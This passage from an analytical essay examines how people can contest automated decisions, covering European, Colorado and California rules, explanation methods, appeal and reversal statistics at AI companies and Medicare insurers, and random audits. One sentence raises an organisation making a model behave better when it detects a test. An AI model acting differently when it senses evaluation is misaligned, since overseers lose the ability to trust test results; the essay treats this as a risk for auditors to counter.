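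For Mara, a good explanation might show that the system counted malicious code samples against her and ignored her profession. She could then correct the sample count or send proof of her job. But the ruling concerns her own data, so it doesn't clearly entitle her to the rate of malicious users among professionals with her score, which is the figure she most needs.

### Two changes to European law

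Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. But it applies only to certain high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, which don't normally include a software company's decision to restrict an account. The right was originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

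At the same time, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest, so the change would matter most to someone who wants to avoid an automated decision altogether.

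### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its start date of 30 June 2026. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a human makes the final choice.

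Suppose a landlord in Colorado uses a score to reject a tenant. The law sets out these steps:

1. Before using the system, the landlord must give notice of it. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of the rejection, the landlord must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The landlord must also explain the tenant's rights and how to request details such as the system's developer and the sources of the data.
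3. The tenant can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected.
4. The tenant can ask a human to reconsider, but the landlord must offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence available, and not default to the system's output. An overseer could check whether reviewers default to the output by giving them closed cases with altered scores.

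The right to correction doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exclusion is partly consistent with the proofs about individual probabilities, since a tenant can't use data to show that a score of 0.10 is the wrong probability for one person. But it also covers scores that data on a group have shown to be wrong. The tenant would have to raise that kind of error in the human review instead.

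A landlord may withhold trade secrets but must tell the tenant when doing so. Unlike the European ruling, the law doesn't send the disputed information to a court. Tenants also can't sue under the law if a landlord ignores it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

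This law wouldn't help Mara, even in Colorado. Its list of covered services doesn't include software accounts, and the law excludes content moderation and activities related to cybersecurity technology.

### California's narrower rules

California's regulations also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover a system only if it makes the decision without real human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender whose loan officers meet this test would be outside California's rules but could still fall under Colorado's.

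Californians covered by the rules get more information. Before using the system, a business must tell them how it works and how the business would make the decision if they opted out. Afterwards, they can ask what the system's output about them was and how the business used it. The business must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, including for certain hiring and admissions tools. The regulations don't mention correcting data used in these decisions, but California has a separate general right to correction.

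California's rules wouldn't help Mara either, because they too apply only to particular services, such as lending, housing and health care.

### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft came out in August 2026, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's guide for employers, describes it as going well beyond the statute. A revised draft followed on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

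One dispute is about whether people may see their scores. The October draft treats a final score as personal data that an organisation must hand over on request. Crenshaw wants organisations to disclose only the categories of data used to produce it, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates.

A single score reveals very little about a model, though many people could pool their scores to learn more. The score is much more useful to someone preparing a challenge, because it shows how strong their evidence must be. If the threshold is 0.05, a user with a score of 0.06 needs evidence that is only about 1.2 times as common among harmless users as among malicious ones. A user with a score of 0.30 needs evidence that is about 8 times as common. Without their scores, neither user knows whether a letter from an employer is likely to be enough.

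Another dispute is over when a system has influenced a decision. Under the October draft, an organisation must assume the system influenced a decision if the decision maker saw its output about the person and the decision matched that output. The organisation can rebut this assumption, for example by showing that the decision maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool.

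Agreement between a tool and a reviewer is weak evidence that the tool influenced the reviewer. If each rejected 80% of applicants at random, they would agree about 68% of the time. But a rejected applicant cannot see the reviewer's notes, while the organisation can keep records of how the reviewer reached the decision, so it seems reasonable to make the organisation provide the evidence.

The October draft also requires organisations to name the sources of their data, including specific data brokers. Crenshaw says this can be impossible with complicated supply chains and that naming categories of sources should be enough. But someone with a wrong debt on file has a strong interest in knowing the broker's name, because the broker might sell the same error to the next lender.

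Businesses also want more time to comply. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months after the final rules, or a grace period. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains by contrast that many of the draft rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

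### What an explanation can prove

Telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the European court suggested, resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation describes the record most similar to the person's own that would have led to a different decision. For example, the company might tell Mara that the system restricted her because she sent 41 samples of malicious code last month, and that it would not have restricted her if she had sent 40.

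Freiesleben and colleagues prove only that if the two records, which differ by one sample, deserve the same decision, the system is wrong about at least one of them. The mistake could be that the company didn't restrict the user with 40 samples. Whenever a score rises gradually and the threshold is fixed, some pairs of nearly identical people will end up on opposite sides. Sometimes that is justified, as when a bank can lend to an applicant aged 18 but not to one aged 17.

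Another common method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a person's record. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores to show whether each feature raises or lowers the score for people with similar records.

LIME might show that a longer account history raises scores near Mara's, when it should lower them. If LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be giving a wrong probability to someone with a similar record. Every decision may still be right. For example, the true probabilities might be 0.14 for a newer account and 0.12 for an older one, while the model reverses them. Both users are above the 0.05 threshold either way.

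Explanations are still useful for finding other evidence. If Mara sent 12 samples and the explanation lists 41, she knows which entry to dispute. Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to justify a review, a strange explanation could also justify an investigation, even if it couldn't settle the dispute.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to more than current explanation methods provide. They think the right to an explanation could include the chance to try other inputs and a report on how much similar models disagree about the person. They present this as an interpretation, and the 2025 judgment doesn't go that far.

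### Letting people question the system

Stewart proposes a right to query the system with altered inputs after an unfavourable decision. People would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 versions of their record, with whatever changes they chose. The organisation would have to run these on the version of the model that made the decision and return the scores, but it could keep the model's workings and training data secret.

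Stewart imagines a hiring system that rejects a 58-year-old applicant because she scores 0.42 and the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She could then appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, though the new score wouldn't automatically reverse the decision. A large shift in her ranking could also be grounds for an appeal, even if the outcome stayed the same.

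The result shows that the system treats a change associated with age as important, which gives her grounds to object to the employer's method. It doesn't show that she would be good at the job. To show that the decision was wrong given her data, she would need a real error in her record and a query showing that correcting it changes the outcome.

This right would let Mara change only the profession in her file and see the new score, as an overseer could. If the score falls to 0.02, the company has a strong reason to verify her job. If it stays at 0.10, she should send proof of her job to a human reviewer. If the system is a language model, she should first submit her unaltered file several times to see how much the score varies by chance.

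Attackers could use the queries to learn how to avoid detection. Stewart answers that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model, but someone with 20 restricted accounts would get 1,000, and an attacker may need to find only one change that works. Stewart accepts that systems for detecting fraud or protecting national security need more caution, and would let only licensed representatives query them. This seems better for Mara's company too.

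Organisations could also cheat, for example by making a model behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties for treating test queries differently.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they got none. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. About 94% of challengers with access succeeded whether they had a detailed explanation or no explanation, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

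These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, and judges may be readier to order disclosure in them, as Stewart acknowledges. In borderline cases, Stewart also coded challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a good argument could itself count as access.

### Huq's case for audits

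The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that individual rights are the best remedy. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he rejects a general right to have a human decide and tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do. He requires, at a minimum, that a tool not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards of performance.

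Huq argues against individual appeals in an essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Citing research that goes back to Meehl, Huq says that adding human review to a statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. Huq also expects appeals to favour people with more money or know-how. When the International Baccalaureate cancelled its 2020 exams, it estimated students' grades and gave families no way to appeal the predicted part. If it had allowed appeals, some families would have been better able than others to challenge a low grade. Appeals would also have left grades that were too high uncorrected, because no student has a reason to challenge one.

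Huq would therefore have an auditor or ombudsman examine the whole system, including how its errors are distributed and whether a better design was available. Such an audit could have caught the errors in Michigan's MiDAS system, which labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of those labels were wrong. Meanwhile, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because the state imposed large penalties for fraud. An auditor who checked 100 of the flagged claims at random would have expected to find about 85 mistakes, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

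MiDAS is weaker support for Huq's claim about human review. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, roughly half the rate for the system alone. Huq is too harsh in calling this not much better than flipping a coin. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, 95% of the claims a coin flip flagged as fraud would be honest. Staff may also have handled different kinds of claims than the system did alone, so the figures don't measure how much staff improved on it.

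Huq also considers whether people have a right to evidence that is sensitive to what they did, in Enoch and colleagues' sense. Huq answers that the point of such evidence is to deter wrongdoing, so it serves the state's interest and individuals have no ground for complaint when it is missing. This seems to overlook the individual's own interest in such evidence. Someone who bought a ticket to Geddes's concert has an obvious interest in a court that can tell ticket holders from gatecrashers.

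### Why a person might need both

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside system-wide regulation. They model it on due process and would apply it to private companies as well as governments. To show what such a right could look like, they examine existing schemes, including the American one for disputing credit card charges. A cardholder can dispute a charge in writing, and the card issuer has to investigate and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A similar rule would let Mara keep working while the company investigated her case, though the company would want an exception for dangerous accounts.

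Audits and appeals correct different mistakes. Among the 10,000 users with a score of 0.10, 2,000 are security professionals, of whom 1,960 are harmless. If a fifth of the harmless professionals appealed and all of them won, 1,568 would remain restricted. An audit that found that 2% of the security professionals were harmful would lead the company to lift the restrictions on all of them.

But the audit would not help the 7,040 harmless people among the other 8,000 users. Their corrected score of 0.12 matches the rate in their group, so the system passes the test and keeps restricting them. A harmless hobbyist can get an account back only by giving the company a fact about herself that the system didn't have. Huq's reasons for preferring audits are strongest when a tool is wrong about a whole group, but people still need appeals when its scores are right on average.

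The law could also let groups make the challenge. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes recognising the people an AI system affects as rights holders, and offers several versions of a group right to contest. An association of security researchers could use such a right to demand that the company investigate a random sample of professionals and publish the rate of malicious users among them. It could do this on behalf of members who have no lawyer, or who don't know that they lost their accounts because of a score.

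## How often appeals are made and how often they succeed

Few people who have the right to contest a decision do so, and those who do may not be typical of everyone affected. Published counts of appeals give two very different success rates. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end in a reversal. The other rate is the share of all bans or denials that end in a reversal, including those nobody appealed. At one AI company, the latest overturn rate is 10.6%, but the company reversed only 0.37% of all its bans.

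### Bans at an AI company

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, equal to 3.5% of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. In the next half-year, bans and appeals each grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Users appealed about the same share of bans as before, but the overturn rate rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. The counts are consistent with the company making more mistakes, its reviewers becoming more lenient, or more users with good cases appealing.

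Earlier overturn rates were also low. Anthropic (2025) reported 1,500 reversals from 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and 1,000 from 35,000 in the first half of 2025.

All these rates are approximate, because someone banned in June may appeal in July and get an answer in August. Anthropic warns on a help page that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the company would have reversed about 14% of those it had decided.

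The bans also have different grounds. The same help page lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. Someone who opens an account in an unsupported country may mean no harm. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic detects violations and enforces its rules with Claude models that act as classifiers, each for a specific type of violation. The company doesn't publish the number of bans for each ground, so nobody outside it can calculate how often it suspends people like Mara or how often their appeals succeed.

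### Denials of medical care

Data on American health insurance are more detailed. Medicare is a public programme mainly for older people, and private insurers provide the cover in Medicare Advantage. They often require prior authorisation, so they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

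For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67%. This doesn't show that appeals became less successful, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and gives more weight to insurers with more members, even if those members rarely appeal. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, but Select Health did. Its *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 reversals.

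*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined requests for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. It found that 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The exact counts appear in Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today article.

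Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, cites a 2024 Senate report that found that denial rates at UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS rose steeply after they started using algorithms to review requests for care. But the published counts don't separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that didn't. For example, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of the nursing requests as a contractor, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed, but the inspector general's summary doesn't identify which of its decisions involved an algorithm.

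### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge an online platform's decision to remove or hide their content or suspend their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and the companies reversed 35% of them.

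These overturn rates are only loosely comparable with the others, because a decision may concern a single post rather than a person's account. The Commission's figures also omit the total number of decisions, so the last column of the table has no entry for them.

| System | Bans or denials | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans or denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
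| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 4.1 million | about 470,000 | about 380,000 | 80.7% | about 9% |
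| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | about 13,500 | 2,445 | 2,313 | 95% | 17% |
| Select Health, one contract, 2025 | 2,461 | 152 | 147 | 97% | 6% |
| EU platforms, two years | – | 165 million | almost 50 million | 30% | – |

Appeal success rates don't show that Medicare insurers are wrong far more often than Anthropic. The insurers decide whether a patient meets written coverage rules, which a reviewer can often settle from the medical file. A patient also has a doctor who can write the appeal. Mara's reviewer, however, has to judge her intentions, mostly from records of what she typed.

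### How many decisions are mistaken

If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. The company has confirmed only 42,000. The true number could be outside this range.

If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the number of mistaken bans is 42,000 divided by the share of wrongly banned users who appealed and won. That gives 84,000 mistakes if half of them did, 210,000 if a fifth did, and 4.2 million if one in a hundred did. The published counts don't include this share. The company can't calculate it from its appeals, because a wrongly banned user who never appeals looks the same in its records as a rightly banned one.

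A company can have a low reversal rate even when most of the people it restricts are harmless. Mara's company restricts 10,000 people at a score of 0.10, and 9,000 of them are harmless. If 350 of the 10,000 appeal and the company restores 37 accounts, its rates will match Anthropic's for early 2026, with 3.5% appealing, 10.6% of appeals succeeding and 0.37% of restrictions reversed. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic's bans are as inaccurate as those of Mara's company, but its appeal figures can't rule that out.

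### Who appeals

The overturn rate could overstate or understate how often decisions are wrong, depending on who appeals. People who know they broke the rules may not bother, which would push the overturn rate above the true error rate. But they may also have nothing to lose by appealing, and an attacker with 50 banned accounts could file 50 appeals, while a wrongly banned hobbyist might switch to another company's model instead. Both would push the overturn rate down.

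Appeal rates in Medicare Advantage vary widely between insurers. KFF's analysis of 2024 found that people appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS's. Differences in the strength of patients' cases seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. CVS's patients may have had more help, or CVS may have denied treatments that mattered more to them.

Appeal and success rates also differ by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) uses the inspector general's data to compare nursing facilities with two more expensive alternatives. Patients appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals, where an average stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000, and won 36% of those appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation, at $24,000 a stay, they appealed 31% and won 43%. For nursing facilities, at $16,000, they appealed only 18% but won 95%.

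This may be because people appeal weaker cases when more money is at stake, or because insurers resist harder when a reversal costs them more. Either explanation would make the overturn rate a poor guide to how often the original denials were wrong.

Having help with an appeal can matter as much as having a strong case. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, cites the head of a nursing home chain who helped residents appeal to continue their stays. Some had to appeal up to 12 times, and they won every time. A resident without help might have given up after the first denial. This supports Huq's worry that appeals favour people with money or know-how.

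Appeals also give a company a skewed picture of whom it wrongly restricts, because some groups appeal more often than others. Of the 9,000 harmless people restricted at Mara's score, 1,960 are security professionals and 7,040 are not. Suppose 30% of the professionals appeal because their work depends on the account, but only 2% of the others do. If every harmless person who appeals wins, the company will restore 588 professionals and about 141 others. Professionals will then make up about four in five of the mistakes it finds through appeals, although they are only 22% of the harmless people it restricted.

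### How reviewers err

Reviewers can reject a good appeal or grant a bad one, so the number of reversals doesn't show how many of the people who appealed were wronged. Suppose about 40,000 of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic came from wrongly banned users. If reviewers restored 70% of those users and 4% of the others, they would make about 42,000 reversals. They would make about the same number if 80,000 of the appeals came from wrongly banned users and they restored 50% of those users and 0.7% of the others.

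A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the original decision will usually repeat the mistake. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an insurer that refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. The insurer's rule allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient had already received a cane. Medicare has no such rule, and the inspector general's doctors concluded that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. An appeal reviewer who applied the insurer's rule would have upheld the refusal.

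Mara faces the same risk if a reviewer checks only that she sent samples of malicious code, which her job requires.

Reversals can also happen when the original decision was reasonable. AHIP, the insurers' association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as doctors submitting incorrect information. If the doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, both the denial and the reversal may have been right. But the inspector general's 2022 report found insurers that asked for records they already had, including one that refused a $3,674 Botox treatment because it had overlooked the patient's history in its own file.

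Insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid a further review. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal, and a reversal by that body can lower the insurer's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to reverse its denials when patients do appeal. This could help explain why UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing appeals it received. Excluding UnitedHealth, the overturn rate was still about 91%.

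An insurer could save money by denying valid requests even if it lost every appeal. Suppose it denied 100 valid requests for nursing care, patients appealed 18 of the denials, and it reversed all 18. Its overturn rate would be 100%, but it would still have avoided paying for the other 82 stays.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

Randomly sampling decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them, avoids the bias of looking only at those people chose to appeal. For the 2022 report, the inspector general's investigators randomly selected 250 denied prior authorisation requests from a single week in June 2019, at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and excluded three that turned out to be ineligible. Experts on Medicare's rules checked the files, and doctors judged whether the treatment was necessary in cases that depended on medical need.

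The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In the same year, according to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. Using the overturn rate as the error rate would therefore overstate it about sixfold, while counting only reversals, about 6% of denials, would understate it by more than half. The comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and KFF's figures cover all insurers for a year.

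The random review also showed that most of the mistakes remained uncorrected. Only about one in five denials of requests that met Medicare's rules were reversed within three months, equal to 2.8% of all denials. In the sample, insurers had reversed every such denial that someone appealed, which suggests that the main obstacle was that most people didn't appeal, though the number of cases was small.

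The investigators' procedure may have made their estimate too low. A panel of three had to confirm the first doctor's judgment that a treatment was necessary, but it reviewed a judgment that treatment was unnecessary only if that doctor wanted to discuss the case. The panel could therefore catch mistakes in the patient's favour more easily than those in the insurer's favour.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied errors in credit reports, which lenders use to score borrowers. In a 2012 report to Congress, it described how 1,001 people went through their reports with expert help and disputed anything that looked like a significant error. About 26% found something to dispute, and the credit bureaus changed at least one report for 21% of all participants, or roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute. A change doesn't prove that the entry was false, because American law requires a bureau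 to delete disputed information it can't verify. The percentages may be out of date, but an overseer could still use the method by choosing restricted users at random and helping them all to appeal.

A random review would work well for an AI company's bans. About 11 million of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. If an overseer reviewed 1,000 of these at random and found 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, or about 140,000 to 340,000 mistaken bans. That would be enough to reject the figure of 1.2 million. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 1,000 cases would be about as informative for 100,000 bans as for 11 million.

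A single sample might reveal little about people like Mara. If only 1% of bans were for suspected cyberattacks, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten such bans. The overseer should therefore draw a separate sample for each ground for banning.

The overseer's reviewers will make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when few of the decisions they review are wrong. Suppose 1% of bans are mistaken, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the mistaken bans but wrongly object to 2% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of 0.8% plus 1.98%, or about 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. The overseer can correct for this by first testing the reviewers on closed cases with known answers. Subtracting 2% from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.78 (80% minus 2%) gives the true rate of 1%.

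The files of people who never appealed also contain less evidence. A patient's file usually includes a doctor's reasons for requesting the treatment, but Mara's contains only what the company recorded, which may not include her contract. The overseer would have to ask the users in the sample for their side. Some won't reply, and they may differ from those who do, so the overseer should report how much the estimate would change if more of those who didn't reply turned out to be harmless.

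Before the review starts, the overseer also has to decide what counts as a mistake. At a score of 0.10, a perfectly calibrated system restricts nine harmless people for every attacker. Reviewers would call 90% of those restrictions mistaken if they asked whether each person was harmless, but might find nothing wrong if they asked whether the data justified a probability above 0.05. If they record both answers, the overseer can tell whether the company needs to correct its scores or reconsider its threshold.

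A random review can also lead to corrections outside the sample. In one of the inspector general's cases, an insurer had refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the provider. The insurer discovered the error only when the investigators asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

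## When an AI company suspects a user: documented cases

A company can wrongly flag thousands of users even if its detector is rarely wrong about harmless people, because harmless users far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 900 malicious accounts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8.3% of its flags are correct.

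The detector flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 90. This raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. Someone who hears that the detector clears 99% of harmless users might mistakenly conclude that a flagged user is almost certainly malicious.

Mara's company would restrict all 10,890 accounts because 8.3% is above its 5% threshold. By the company's weighting, restricting them does 9,990 units of harm, while leaving them alone does 17,100.

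The company could have staff check each flag first. If they confirm 90% of the flags on malicious accounts and 5% of the flags on harmless ones, about 62% of the confirmed flags are right. But if they react to the same signs as the detector and confirm half of the flags on harmless accounts, only 14% are right.

As with AI-writing detectors, the false alarms may mostly affect a few kinds of people. If 10,000 of the harmless users are security professionals and the detector flags 40% of them, they account for 4,000 of the 9,990 false alarms.

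### A weaker model instead of a ban

Companies can respond to a flag with something milder than a ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of the coding tool Codex, describes safeguards that the company introduced in 2026 with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that it could affect security professionals doing legitimate work.

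Affected users can see which model answered, report a mistake, and regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. Mara can keep working with a weaker model, which is much better for her than losing her account.

A milder measure also justifies a lower threshold. If switching users to the weaker model stops attackers as well as a ban does, but does a tenth of the harm to a harmless user, a miss is 190 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19, and the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The company would then have reason to act against many more harmless people, though each would lose less. If the weaker model stops attackers less reliably than a ban, the threshold should be higher than 0.5%.

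OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. One suspicious request would then not necessarily affect a researcher's other work.

### What identity proves about intent

An identity check only establishes who a user is, but it can change the probability that they are malicious, because attackers may be less willing to take it. Suppose 80% of the 9,990 harmless users and 20% of the 900 malicious ones pass the check. Among those who pass, 2.2% are malicious, compared with 8.3% before the check.

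Among the others, the rate rises to 26%. This group includes 1,998 harmless people, some of whom may have refused because they didn't want to give a technology company their documents. The check makes them look more suspicious, although they have done nothing new.

If attackers pass the identity check as often as everyone else, for instance by using stolen documents, the rate stays at 8.3% in both groups. The company therefore needs to know how often attackers pass before it can treat a verified identity as evidence of good intent.

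Verification can also change what people do. An attacker who has given a real name is easier to prosecute and will find it harder to return after a ban. This is a good reason to require identification for dangerous tools, even if you can't infer anything about a person's plans from their identity.

OpenAI now calls the access programme Daybreak. Its users must own the systems they work on or have permission to test them. This requirement is more relevant to Mara's case than her name, and a client contract could show she has permission.

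A researcher whom OpenAI's verification check wrongly rejects has little recourse. OpenAI warns on a troubleshooting page that support staff can't override or explain a result, and that people can't retry or appeal. The company also removed some individual users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access.

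### A ban for work on a television

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that log4j had used Codex to reverse engineer Samsung televisions, which means working out how their software operates by examining the finished product. People do this to remove advertising or repair abandoned devices, and attackers do it to find weaknesses.

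The fullest account of what happened next is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI banned the account on 23 October, two days after log4j published details of the television work, and cut off about $500 of credit. The researcher denied ever using OpenAI's tools to find vulnerabilities for an attack. On 3 November, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it.

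OpenAI's apology shows that the ban was a mistake, but not that any probability estimate was wrong. The email didn't explain the error or mention reverse engineering. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, had written publicly that nothing prohibited reverse engineering with Codex and that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". If so, log4j didn't need to prove good intentions, because the company's own rules allowed the work.

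Mara could use the same argument if the company's rules permit studying malicious code. She should ask which rule she broke before offering evidence about her character.

Koebler found other people who reported warnings or restrictions after similar work. OpenAI could find out how many of these were mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the accounts it had restricted for reverse engineering.

The restoration of log4j's account doesn't show that an ordinary appeal would have worked. The case drew wide attention, and an OpenAI engineer commented on such blocks before the company restored the account. A user whose case drew no attention might have waited longer or heard nothing.

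### When a document can replace the estimate

Errors are easier to correct when they concern a fact that someone can look up, such as a person's age. ChatGPT estimates whether each user is under 18 and gives those it classifies as minors a version with extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when it is active and the age the user gave. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it also uses the version with extra protections.

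According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whom the system misclassifies can verify their age with Persona, an outside company, by taking a live selfie or uploading an official identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. The user doesn't have to argue about any of these signals, because a passport shows that someone is 40 even if most people with the same habits are 15.

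The selfie is weaker evidence than the document. Persona may send OpenAI only an estimate of the person's age, so a 19-year-old who looks young may get a second wrong estimate. Some accounts also don't have the option to verify.

The high base rate of minors also makes age flags more reliable. Suppose 100,000 of 1,000,000 users are under 18, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Two thirds of its 135,000 flags are right, even though its false positive rate is five times that of the detector of malicious accounts. The mistakes also do less harm, because a misclassified adult keeps the account and loses only some features and content.

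These adults still lose some privacy, since they have to show their face or a document to correct the company's mistake. But their corrections give the company true answers to check its judgments against, which it lacks in Mara's case. It could count the users it had placed in the teenage version who later proved they were adults. That count would be a minimum, because it would miss adults who never bothered to correct the mistake.

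Mara can document facts that bear on whether she means harm, such as her employer or a client's permission, but not her intent itself. A reviewer must then judge how much those facts matter.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

A company can also err by doing too little about a dangerous person. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. After reviewing it, staff banned the user and considered telling the police, but did not. In February 2026, that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

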